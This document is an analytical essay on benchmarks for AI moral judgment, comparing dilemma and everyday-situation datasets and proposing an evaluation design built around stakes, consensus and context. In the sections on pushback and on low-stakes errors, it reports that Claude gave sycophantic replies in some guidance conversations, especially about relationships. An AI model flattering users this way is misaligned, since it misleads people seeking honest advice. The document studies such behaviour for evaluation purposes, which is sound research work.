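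A dataset counts as a descendant if it includes part of an earlier one or uses its items as examples. MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, includes moral scenarios from ETHICS. OpenAI published translations of MMLU, and a later benchmark, Global-MMLU, took 10 of its 14 human-translated languages from them. Mistakes can spread this way. In the French version of one item, the narrator turns up the radio until it is as loud as the neighbour. In the German version, the narrator turns it up to keep the neighbour awake, which is much easier to condemn.

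Both surveys can be right because one counts papers and the other counts datasets. Anyone can give a model a trolley problem by typing a paragraph, without publishing a dataset, and a single Reddit dataset can supply material for many later datasets. The surveys also cover different material. Clausen and colleagues' list omits the Moral Machine and Jin and colleagues' multilingual trolley problems, two of the largest collections of dramatic cases.

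### Where five datasets got their cases and labels

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples about justice, virtue, duty, well-being and commonsense morality. Crowdworkers wrote most of them. For the commonsense part, each worker described one act that was clearly wrong and another that wasn't. Other workers then labelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those on which the labellers disagreed. In one item, the narrator talks loudly in a crowded cinema, which is labelled wrong. Another 11,000 or so commonsense scenarios are longer posts from Reddit. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement.

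To preserve disagreement, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) recorded in *Scruples* how many commenters gave each verdict on 32,766 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, for a total of 626,714 judgments. In one post, the writer says "Sorry, not interested" and closes the door before a salesperson can speak. All seven commenters who gave a verdict blamed the salesperson. The median post had only eight judgments, so many of the recorded splits are rough estimates of opinion on the forum.

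Scruples also has 10,000 "dilemmas", each a random pair of actions taken from the posts. Crowdworkers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one case, all five workers thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Nobody has to choose between those two acts in real life, so the task tests how people rank wrongs more than how they resolve dilemmas.

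*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Social-Chem-101, a dataset built from 104,000 one-sentence situations taken from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories. Crowdworkers used these situations as prompts to write 292,000 short rules, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. One rule is that it is rude to use a blender at five in the morning. Workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule. The labels therefore record the norms that individual workers stated and their guesses about public opinion, which may differ from survey results.

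*DailyDilemmas* used GPT-4 to turn actions from Social-Chem-101 into 1,360 dilemmas, 80 on each of 17 topics. For example, GPT-4 took the case of a guest who dislikes the food at a friend's dinner, added that the friend had put a lot of effort into the meal, and asked whether the guest should eat it. It also listed the values behind each choice, such as care if the guest eats the food and honesty if the guest refuses. The dataset has no human verdicts, so it can show which values a model favours but not whether people would make the same choice.

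Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *CLASH*, criticized earlier work on value conflicts as "limited to everyday scenarios", the opposite of the charge about trolley problems. Their dataset has 345 high-stakes dilemmas from websites about ethics in medicine, business, journalism and government. In one, a psychiatrist considers training to give hormone therapy to transgender adolescents, but worries that patients might then hide their doubts from him.

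Each question in CLASH describes a character with certain values and asks whether that character would find an action acceptable. A model can answer correctly by applying the stated values, even if they are values most people would reject. CLASH therefore tests whether a model can take a described point of view. Its labels don't record what people themselves think should be done, so accuracy on CLASH doesn't measure agreement with the public.

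### How the answer depends on what is counted

The table compares several ways to count cases. Its case counts exclude translations because the largest dataset in Snoswell and colleagues' survey, which has more than 97,000 trolley variants, repeats 460 scenarios in 107 languages.

| What is counted | Artificial or high-stakes dilemmas | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, out of 69 | 37 used artificial dilemmas | 24 used staged scenarios, 14 used found cases |
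| Datasets, out of 45 | No separate count | At most 27 belong to the family of the three main sources |
| Cases | 460 multilingual trolley scenarios, 345 in CLASH | 104,000 in Social-Chem-101, 32,766 in Scruples |
| Human responses | 39.61 million in the Moral Machine | 626,714 in Scruples |

The charge that ethics benchmarks favor dramatic dilemmas has some support if one counts papers, and more if one counts human responses, since the Moral Machine collected about 63 times as many as Scruples. It does not hold for these collections of cases. Human reactions to everyday disputes are also plentiful. One study of r/AmItheAsshole used 36.9 million comments, though not every comment contains a verdict.

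Whether trolley problems are oversampled also depends on the benchmark's purpose. Almost nobody will ever divert a trolley, so including even one such case overrepresents them relative to ordinary life. But a test for a system that will help allocate kidneys should include more life-and-death choices than most people face. If a chatbot mainly gives advice about friends and relatives, making such choices a quarter of its test would be far too many.

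### Everyday cases selected for conflict

Datasets of everyday situations are not random samples of everyday life. For example, about 71% of the situations in Social-Chem-101 come from confessions, disputes on r/AmItheAsshole or letters to Dear Abby.

GPT-4 had to add a conflict to every case in *DailyDilemmas*. Eating food you dislike is usually a minor matter, but it became a dilemma because a friend had worked hard on it. To check that the cases were realistic, the researchers compared 90 of them with 30 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and judged about half to be similar. This suggests the cases resemble quarrels people post about, but those posts are also selected for conflict.

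Clausen and colleagues also warn that using a model's writing to test models is circular. GPT-4 chose which considerations to mention in these dilemmas, so it may have left out ones that models tend to overlook.

ETHICS excludes ambiguous cases and avoids divisive subjects such as mercy killing. ETHICS and Scruples both include Reddit posts about similar quarrels, but Scruples keeps those that split the forum. Since models match people better when people agree with one another, a model could do much better on ETHICS than on Scruples even though the stakes were the same.

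Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 contentious Reddit posts to see whether models could tell them from clear-cut ones. The three models they tested in 2020 scored between 56% and 69% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Training only on clear-cut cases gives a model little information about where people disagree.

Lee and colleagues selected for difficulty by testing GPT-4o on a small sample of cases and keeping websites where it scored below 60% on at least one type of question. GPT-5 later answered 86% of the questions about acceptability correctly, but only 24% of those about characters who valued both sides equally. Two people who answered a sample of the questions scored 92.8% overall. Part of the gap between GPT-5 and these people may come from choosing websites where a similar model did poorly, so the scores are not a fair estimate of how models handle high-stakes cases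 in general.

### Packaging

A test item on a realistic subject can still be unrealistic if it describes only the details that matter morally. In the ETHICS item about the cinema, the narrator was talking loudly during the film in a crowded room, and almost every detail given counts towards the verdict. Someone who was there would also have noticed the trailers, the smell of popcorn and a dropped glove, and would have had to recognise that the talking was the problem.

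Snoswell and colleagues use the term "moral packaging" for scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts in advance. They found it in almost all the papers they reviewed. In their view, such scenarios do 99% of the work for the model and test it only on the remaining 1%. Those numbers are rhetorical, but the objection is reasonable. The one exception they identified was Jiminy Cricket, a set of text-based games in which the model must pick out moral considerations as it plays.

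Both dramatic and everyday tests present situations in which someone has already selected the facts. A trolley problem contains almost no irrelevant detail, and "reading in church" contains even less. Reddit posts contain more, but the writer still chooses which facts to include. This makes them a fairly realistic test for a chatbot, since users who ask for advice also choose what to tell it. They are less realistic for an AI agent that has to notice a problem while sorting someone's email.

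Lee and colleagues tested whether the amount of detail matters by replacing their long narratives with summaries. Across six open models, accuracy on the main question was 0.65 percentage points higher with the full narratives. The extra detail therefore didn't lower accuracy on average, but this is weak evidence against the objection to packaging, because the questions still stated the character's values, so the models didn't have to find the relevant considerations themselves.

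### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested that ability more directly in two experiments. In the first, they gave six models 12 cases from published sources, including *DailyDilemmas*. The models had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion and identify what further information would help.

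Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions about some of the cases, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each case. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. The researchers turned these choices into a score, β, for each model, with the human answers set at zero. The chance that a model's answer beats the human one is

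P(model wins) = e^β / (1 + e^β),

so that a score of 0 means an even chance.

The second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories. The cases mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, and GPT-4o had removed morally loaded language that might give the answer away. Professional philosophers and new members of the public answered the questions, and 586 new judges compared the answers. The table uses the published scores to estimate how often each model would beat the human answer at identifying the relevant features. A dash means the difference from the human answers was not statistically significant.

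| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than people on any task. On the new cases, three models did worse than people at identifying the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing them. But no model differed significantly from people in the reasons it gave or the conclusion it reached. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task.

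Kilov and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks may considerably overestimate models' moral reasoning. The models' drop in performance between the experiments supports this, but irrelevant detail may not be the only cause, because the cases, wording, human answers and judges also changed. If the best human answers were better in the second experiment, every model would look worse even if its own answers were just as good.

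The results also depend on other people's judgments of the answers, and the judges agreed with one another only moderately. In the first experiment, an average of about 72% of them preferred the same answer, while random choices would have produced a majority of a little over 60%. In the second experiment, judges rated the models' conclusions about as highly as people's, so the study gives little reason to think that irrelevant details make models reach different verdicts from people. It is better evidence that models can miss relevant facts when nobody points them out. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing such facts.

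### When test items enter training data

The published cases may have been easier for another reason, which is that the models could have seen them in training. This can happen with any public benchmark, and fixed datasets are especially vulnerable because the same items stay online for years. Suppose a model would answer 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly without help, but has memorised the answers to 30% of them. Its score would be

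0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86.

The apparent improvement from 80% to 86% would say nothing about how well it judged new cases.

Copying between datasets makes the problem worse. If a model has memorised an item from ETHICS, it may also do better on later benchmarks that include the item, so good results on several benchmarks would be weaker evidence than they appear.

Snoswell et al. and Kilov et al. both raise this risk, but neither measured how much it affects scores. It could inflate agreement on both dramatic dilemmas and everyday situations, since trolley problems are famous and Reddit posts appear online beside the forum's verdicts. Without a measurement, there is no way to tell where it inflates agreement more.

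### Dilemmas as a yardstick

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects to using moral dilemmas as benchmarks at all. Image-recognition benchmarks work because each photograph has a correct label, which a moral dilemma lacks. Philosophers compare cases like Switch and Footbridge because the outcomes are the same but people's intuitions differ, which suggests that something besides the outcome matters. The comparison is meant to help them find a theory that explains the difference, and it doesn't establish which choice is right.

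Surveys such as the Moral Machine record what people prefer. LaCroix warns that researchers who substitute those preferences for moral truth may reinforce the habit in one another until they no longer notice it. This is a strong objection to calling one model "more ethical" than another on the grounds that its answers are closer to the Moral Machine's results. It is much weaker when the aim is to measure agreement with people, because their preferences are then what the researchers want to know.

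The objection applies beyond trolley problems, since the labels in ETHICS and Scruples are also people's opinions. Snoswell and colleagues found that 75% of the papers they reviewed compared models with some reference answer, and they argue that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems. Clausen and colleagues suggest that researchers report "agreement" instead of "accuracy" to make their purpose clearer.

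A separate objection concerns external validity, or whether test results carry over to the situations where people will use a model. Snoswell and colleagues argue that good results on simplified cases may give false confidence about how models will behave in messier conditions. Sauter and Schirmer's results give this concern some support because models that matched people on dilemmas about strangers did not necessarily react as people did when family members replaced the strangers.

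The main argument for using dilemmas is that they give researchers control. The Switch and Footbridge versions of the trolley problem differ in only a few details, so if a model answers them differently, there are few possible reasons, whereas two Reddit quarrels may differ in many ways. Clausen and colleagues note that scholars who write their own scenarios can control the topic and structure, and that many psychology questionnaires have been tested for years and have publicly available human answers.

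Dilemmas can also attract very large human samples. The Moral Machine's was large enough for its creators to separate the effects of nine attributes.

Everyday cases can offer much of the same control as dramatic dilemmas. Strimling and colleagues systematically varied behaviours and settings, and Sharma and colleagues changed only people's gender in Reddit disputes. The Moral Machine's sample of millions of decisions is a more distinctive advantage, but it only makes estimates more precise for the kind of case that visitors judged, which involved cars with failed brakes. It reveals very little about everyday questions such as when a guest should go home.

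## How to build an evaluation from everyday situations

Researchers have already gathered most of the materials for a study that separates stakes from consensus, though for other purposes. The first step is to find situations like those people actually face.

### Where to find the situations

The most direct method is to interrupt people during the day and ask what has just happened. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues did this in *Morality in everyday life* (2014), prompting 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada by smartphone five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour and, if so, described it.

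Participants sent 13,240 reports, of which 28.9% mentioned a moral or immoral act. About half of the acts concerned care or harm, 14% fairness and 13% honesty. Slightly more than half were good deeds, which dilemma collections mostly leave out.

Phone reports also have gaps. Three days is too short to catch many rare events, such as a custody dispute, and a brief note seldom contains enough background for anyone else to judge the case. Participants may not have noticed or admitted their own offences. Because participants were asked about moral and immoral acts, someone whose guest had stayed too long might not have reported it. A new survey could also ask whether anyone had behaved awkwardly, or whether the participant had been unsure what to do.

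Forum posts contain far more detail. Yudkin and colleagues sorted 369,161 of them into 29 types of dilemma under six themes: fairness, feelings, harm, honesty, relationships and social norms. Human coders spent more than 1,300 hours developing and applying the list, and a program trained on 5,090 labelled posts then classified the full set. The table shows ten of the types. The shares add up to more than 100% because a post can belong to several.

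| Type | What someone may have done | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Relational transgression | Something the other person in a relationship disapproves of | 44.2% |
| Overreaction | Responded too strongly to someone's behaviour | 35.7% |
| Relational omission | Failed to do what the other person expects | 24.0% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 22.9% |
| Rudeness | Been impolite | 21.2% |
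| Revelation | Told a hurtful truth | 14.3% |
| Private feeling | Felt something inappropriate without showing it | 12.7% |
| Broken promise | Gone back on a commitment | 9.0% |
| Judgmentalness | Passed judgment on someone | 8.7% |
| Privacy violation | Intruded on someone's privacy | 2.3% |

A list like this helps researchers avoid filling a test with one kind of quarrel. It can also correct mistaken intuitions about what matters. For example, commenters blamed the poster more often for being judgmental (43% of verdicts) than for intentional harm (39%), and least often for relational omissions (24%).

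People post on the forum when they doubt their own conduct and want strangers to judge it, so it misses people who offend others without realising it and the many occasions when everyone behaves well. When Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 Americans to describe a time they had worried about being in the wrong, the frequencies of the 29 types correlated at 0.73 with those on the forum. But because the question asked about worry, the survey also missed the things people do wrong without worrying.

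Records of what users ask chatbots are the closest match to how people use models for advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only one conversation per user left 639,000, and in about 6% of these the user asked for personal guidance. Of those requests, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money. A test made up only of quarrels between friends and relatives would therefore miss most of the advice people seek.

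A model sorted these records, and they cover one company's users, who are not typical of the public. They also leave out anyone who didn't think to ask. The conversations are private, which makes them hard to access. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let outside groups write fixed questions for Claude to answer about each conversation in a sample. Researchers could use such questions to count how often users ask about, say, a broken promise.

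For a test of chatbot advice, user records are the best guide to the mix of topics. Forum posts are a good model for how people tell a story, and phone reports can add the good deeds and unremarkable moments that the other sources lack. Writers could use all three to make up new situations without copying anyone's private conversation.

### Measuring the stakes

Chen and colleagues offer a workable way to measure stakes. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rate each of their 135 Reddit disputes three times on the scale from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings. The median was 4. Nineteen disputes scored 2 or below, including one about refusing to let a stranger with children cut into a queue. Forty-eight scored 5 or above, and one of the three that scored 7 was about surrendering a sister's child to protective services.

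The three ratings were identical for 98 disputes and differed by one point for the other 37. Consistent ratings can still be wrong, so the researchers also compared the model with people. Three annotators chose the higher-stakes post in each of 68 pairs. The model had an F1 score of 0.85 against their majority choice, while the individual annotators averaged 0.88. The annotators had a slight advantage because each one's vote counted towards the majority.

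This is good evidence that the model ranks disputes in roughly the order people would. It is weaker evidence that the model's ratings are accurate, because a model could rank every pair correctly and still give a 5 to disputes that most people would call a 3. People should therefore rate the final test items too. Otherwise, a model that tends to overlook some danger might rate a dangerous case as low-stakes and then misjudge it, and the test would wrongly count this as a failure on a low-stakes case.

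The 135 disputes are not varied enough to serve as the test. Only five scored above 6, and none that affected strangers scored above 5. If researchers compared the most and least serious of them, they would also be comparing family matters with encounters between strangers. The disputes are also unusually divisive, because Chen and colleagues wanted to study controversy and chose 105 of them from posts where at least 30% of commenters took the minority side. Writers would have to add cases on which nearly everyone agrees and serious cases between strangers, such as whether to leave a lost child with a station guard in order to catch a train.

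### Collecting human judgments

Raters should give their verdicts before they learn what anyone else thinks, as Chen and colleagues' experiment shows. Each of 2,159 participants read two of the disputes, gave a verdict on each and rated their confidence in it. Some then saw how Reddit users' verdicts had split, how certain each side had sounded, or both, but not the users' arguments. The control group sorted the disputes by topic instead. Everyone then judged the same disputes again.

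| What participants saw | Changed verdict or became less confident | Became more confident |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How the verdicts split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The last column leaves out people whose confidence was already at the maximum. Among participants who saw only the split, judgments on the minority side weakened more than three times as often as judgments on the majority side. One participant said that a nearly even split left them "a little uncertain either way".

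Showing people the votes makes a group look more united than it was. Chen and colleagues found no consistent link between the stakes of a dispute and how often people revised their judgments. But each dispute had only 6 to 10 responses per condition, so they could have missed a modest link.

The number of raters depends on what the researchers want to estimate. If a share *p* of the population would blame someone and *n* people judge the case, the survey's margin of error is about

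1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

For an evenly divided case, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 18 percentage points with 30 raters, 10 points with 100 and 5 points with 400. Thirty raters are enough to separate near-unanimous cases from divided ones, but too few to tell a 50% split from a 65% one. Estimating only the average rating takes fewer raters than estimating the whole spread of ratings.

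In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, an average of 54 people in each society rated each scenario, with a range from 1 to 217. The main results appear in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). Societies largely agreed on which behaviours were more appropriate than others, but some were stricter overall. Societies that put more weight on care, fairness and liberty than on loyalty, authority and purity were generally more permissive, especially about vulgar behaviour, but less permissive about behaviour that people consider inconsiderate.

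Participants in the study also said what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of a behaviour. Factors other than the behaviour itself, chiefly the setting, explained only 9% of the variation in whether people called it vulgar, but 60% for "inconsiderate" and 79% for "lacks sense". A test of whether models understand settings should therefore include acts such as laughing out loud, which is inconsiderate in a library but welcome at a party. Cursing would be less useful because people object to it for much the same reason everywhere.

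Human ratings also go out of date. In all 22 societies with comparable data from about twenty years earlier, crying had become more acceptable, by an average of 0.56 points on a six-point scale. Listening to music on headphones had become more acceptable in all but one, and arguing had become less acceptable in most. A model that matches a twenty-year-old survey perfectly might still give poor advice about how to behave at a funeral or in an office today.

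Surveying many countries creates practical problems. The study left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait, to comply with local ethics reviews. The share of participants who passed an attention check also varied greatly between societies. Researchers would do better to survey five or six countries, with enough raters in each to measure disagreement there, than to spread the same number of people over ninety.

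### Crossing stakes with consensus and context

To isolate the effect of stakes, researchers need cases that differ in stakes but divide people to the same degree. One workable design has 360 situations in three equal groups: everyday situations with low stakes (1 or 2 on the scale), everyday situations with high stakes (6 or 7), and dramatic dilemmas. Each group would contain 40 situations on which at least 90% of people agree, 40 with a majority of 70% to 80%, and 40 with a majority of no more than 60%.

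Each situation would have a version of about 50 words and another of about 400, making 720 items. The longer version would add background and irrelevant detail, so that models have to find the relevant facts. With 100 raters per item, the researchers would need 72,000 judgments. If each person judged 20 items, 3,600 people per country would be enough, and no one would see both versions of the same situation.

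Many of the situations could come in matched sets. For example, Dana promises to lend her brother Leo the car and then refuses. The promise, the relationship and the refusal stay the same across the set, but in a low-stakes version Leo wants the car to go to the cinema, and in a high-stakes version he needs it to take his daughter to an operation.

More people would probably blame Dana in the version with the operation, so the versions would differ in consensus as well as stakes. The writers could try to offset this by saying in the high-stakes version that Leo damaged the car the last time he borrowed it. A pilot with 30 raters per item would show whether the versions divide people about equally. The final scores should come from new raters, because an item can look evenly split in a small pilot by chance.

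The main comparison would then be

effect of stakes = average of (error on low-stakes cases − error on high-stakes cases),

where the researchers calculate the difference separately at each level of consensus and each length before averaging. A positive number would mean that models match people better when more is at stake. The table gives invented errors, in percentage points, for one model.

| Consensus | Everyday, low stakes | Everyday, high stakes | Dramatic dilemmas |
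|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 70% to 80% | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| No more than 60% | 43 | 40 | 43 |
| Average | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The effect of stakes here is 25 − 23 = 2 points, and the gap between low-stakes everyday cases and dramatic dilemmas is only 1 point. Now suppose someone tested the same model on a less balanced collection. Of its dramatic dilemmas, 60% are near-unanimous, 30% have a clear majority and 10% are almost even. For its everyday cases, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The model's average error would be 14.5 points on the dramatic dilemmas and 30.5 on the everyday cases, a gap of 16 points due almost entirely to the choice of cases.

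The design also indicates how small an effect the researchers could detect. If errors within each cell of the table have a standard deviation of 20 points from one situation to another, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 120 situations is

20 × √(1/120 + 1/120) = 2.6 points.

An effect of 2 points could easily be chance, but one of 6 or more would be hard to explain by chance. Reporting a model's errors in points also avoids range restriction, which can lower correlations when the cases are similar.

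Matching cases on consensus may select unusual serious cases, because people may often divide evenly over small quarrels but rarely over serious ones. The effect of stakes in the matched cases could then differ from the effect across the situations people meet in everyday life. Researchers could report both effects by first comparing the matched cases, then weighting each combination of stakes and consensus by how often it occurs.

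A single question may also miss sycophancy that appears after a user pushes back. According to Anthropic, users pushed back on Claude's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude's replies were sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. For some items, the researchers could therefore add a follow-up message in which Dana insists she was right but gives no new information, and record whether the model changes its verdict.

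### Scoring verdicts against the spread of opinion

The basic score could be the gap between the percentage of people who give a verdict and the percentage of the model's answers that give it, as Russo and colleagues used. Two groups of 100 raters judging the same case would differ by chance, by about 6 percentage points on average if opinion is evenly split and about 2.5 points if 95% of people agree. Researchers should compare a model's score with those figures rather than with zero.

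Each model should also answer a separate question, such as "Out of 100 adults in this country, how many would say Dana was in the wrong?" Suppose people are divided, but a model's verdict is always that Dana was wrong. If it estimates that only 55 people would agree, its estimate reflects the division even though its verdicts do not, and it could serve users well if it mentioned the disagreement. If it estimates 95, it would mislead anyone who asked whether other people would object.

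The possible verdicts should include that both parties were at fault, that neither was, and that the account leaves out something important. Because most accounts are one-sided, a model should get credit for questions about missing facts, such as whether Dana had promised Leo the car. The researchers could ask the human raters what else they would want to know, and use their answers to decide how much credit to give.

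### Scoring the reasoning separately

Whether a model reaches the usual verdict doesn't show how well it reasoned, so its reasoning needs a separate score. The largest attempt to score moral reasoning this way is *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, which has 1,000 scenarios, many of them everyday ones adapted from *DailyDilemmas*. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria for each scenario, for a total of 23,018 criteria. A criterion might require a response to identify someone the decision affects or to explain a trade-off.

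The experts weighted each criterion from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential. A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, checks whether the response meets each criterion. GPT-5 agreed with human graders slightly more often, but grading a set of responses with it cost about $156, compared with $2 for GPT-oss-120b.

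If reasoning is scored separately from the verdict, the rubrics must not favour one verdict, and Chiu and colleagues checked that theirs did not. Experts wrote high-quality essays of about 500 words for opposite conclusions on 30 scenarios, and the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. These scores also show that good expert essays can miss many of the criteria, so a model that misses many is not necessarily reasoning badly.

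Chiu and colleagues graded the steps that 14 reasoning models wrote out before answering. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. In several model families, the smallest model scored highest. The researchers suggest that smaller models write out more steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. When they adjusted for length, the largest model scored highest in most families.

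Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that such scores underestimate what models know. They had models write a rubric for each scenario, as the experts had done. The rubrics by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the content in the human rubrics. The same models scored 68 to 72 when they wrote ordinary answers.

Four small models covered 81% to 86% of the human content in their rubrics, but their ordinary answers scored only 54 to 58. The coverage is good evidence that the models can identify most of the considerations that experts think relevant. It is weaker evidence that they can weigh those considerations, because a model can list them all without deciding between them.

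*MoReBench*'s instructions require each criterion to describe something that most good answers would include, whatever their line of argument. Zhu and Lazar then used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to check 11,450 criteria and rewrite the 44% that broke this rule. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although their answers had not changed.

| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
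|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

A criterion can be too narrow. In Dana's case, a narrow criterion might require a response to say that her promise outweighs her own need for the car. A careful answer that took the promise seriously but sided with Dana would then fail. A more general criterion would require only that the response consider the promise, so the same answer would pass.

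General criteria are fairer to answers that reach different conclusions, but they are also easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored within about a point of GPT-5.4 under both sets of criteria. The two models may reason about these scenarios almost equally well, but it seems more likely that the rubrics mostly measure how many considerations an answer mentions, given how much length affects the scores. Another weakness is that the models that rewrote the criteria were among those whose scores rose.

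Researchers evaluating everyday judgment should settle their rubrics before anyone sees a model's answers, and people should make the final edits. The researchers should also use the same rubrics to score human answers, including some deliberately poor ones. If a rubric gives similar scores to a thoughtful paragraph about Dana and a list of everything that might matter, those scores are a poor measure of reasoning. Publishing the reasoning and verdict scores separately would keep changes to the rubric from altering the measure of agreement.

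### Situations where nothing is wrong

Most moments in ordinary life raise no moral question. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, 71% of reports mentioned no moral or immoral act. A test that contains only conflicts can't show whether a model identifies offences where there are none. Models may make this error, since they punish small inequalities in economic games and overpredict how often onlookers confront people.

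The share of a model's warnings that are false depends on how common real offences are. If a model flagged 95% of offences and 20% of innocent scenes, 83% of its warnings would be right in a test where half the scenes contained an offence. Participants in Hofmann and colleagues' study mentioned an immoral act in 13.6% of reports. If offences were that common in the test, only 43% of the same model's warnings would be right.

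The design could include another 120 scenes in which people behave acceptably. Some should be plainly innocent, such as a guest who thanks the host and leaves at ten. Others should resemble an offence, such as a woman who reads her husband's messages aloud because he is driving and has asked her to. Human raters should judge these scenes too, because others may disagree with the writer about what is innocent.

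### Keeping the items new

Memorisation is a particular risk with old items. Chen and colleagues' 135 disputes, for example, come from Nguyen and colleagues' collection, which ends in April 2020. *MoReBench* keeps half of its scenarios private to reduce this risk.

Keeping items private only partly protects against memorisation, since anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the items to the company that runs it. Writing new situations every year from new phone reports and user questions would be a more lasting solution. The researchers could then compare each model's scores on old and new items with the same stakes, consensus and length. If a model did clearly better on the old items, memorisation would be a likely cause. New raters should judge both sets at the same time, so that a change in people's opinions isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

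### Whether low-stakes errors matter

A reasonable objection to all this work is that mistakes about dinner guests do little harm, so researchers should concentrate on cases where a bad answer could injure someone. The usual reply is that small mistakes are far more common. To compare them, one can estimate

total harm = number of conversations × share with an error × average harm per error.

In Anthropic's sample of about 37,700 guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 9% overall but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the sample, so they account for roughly 1,100 sycophantic conversations, a third of all the sycophantic ones.

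Suppose one in 20 of these, or about 55, prolonged a quarrel. Suppose also that 40 conversations in the sample involved a risk of serious injury, and that the model gave dangerous advice in two of them (5%), each time leading to an injury. The prolonged quarrels would do more total harm only if an injury were less than about 28 times as bad as a prolonged quarrel, and many people would say it is much worse than that. Frequency alone therefore doesn't answer the objection.

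However, the estimate could easily change. If half of the sycophantic replies prolonged a quarrel, the threshold would be about 280. The harm from each reply may also grow when the same person asks for advice every week. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of a single conversation with an affirming chatbot, but nobody seems to have measured the effect of a year of such conversations. Anthropic cites research by the UK AI Security Institute which found that people are very likely to follow AI advice whether the stakes are low or high.

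The objection is also a poor argument for testing dramatic dilemmas. Anthropic found many high-stakes questions in its users' conversations, including ones about medication doses, infant care and immigration. Some users said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't afford or reach a professional. A researcher who wants to prevent serious harm should start with questions like these, because users are far more likely to ask them than to ask about a runaway trolley.

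Researchers could publish the error rate at each level of stakes, along with an estimate of how often such cases arise. They should not hide a weighting inside an overall score, because people will disagree about how many prolonged quarrels are as bad as one injury. With separate error rates, a company that runs a medical chatbot and one that runs a companion app could apply different weights to the same results.
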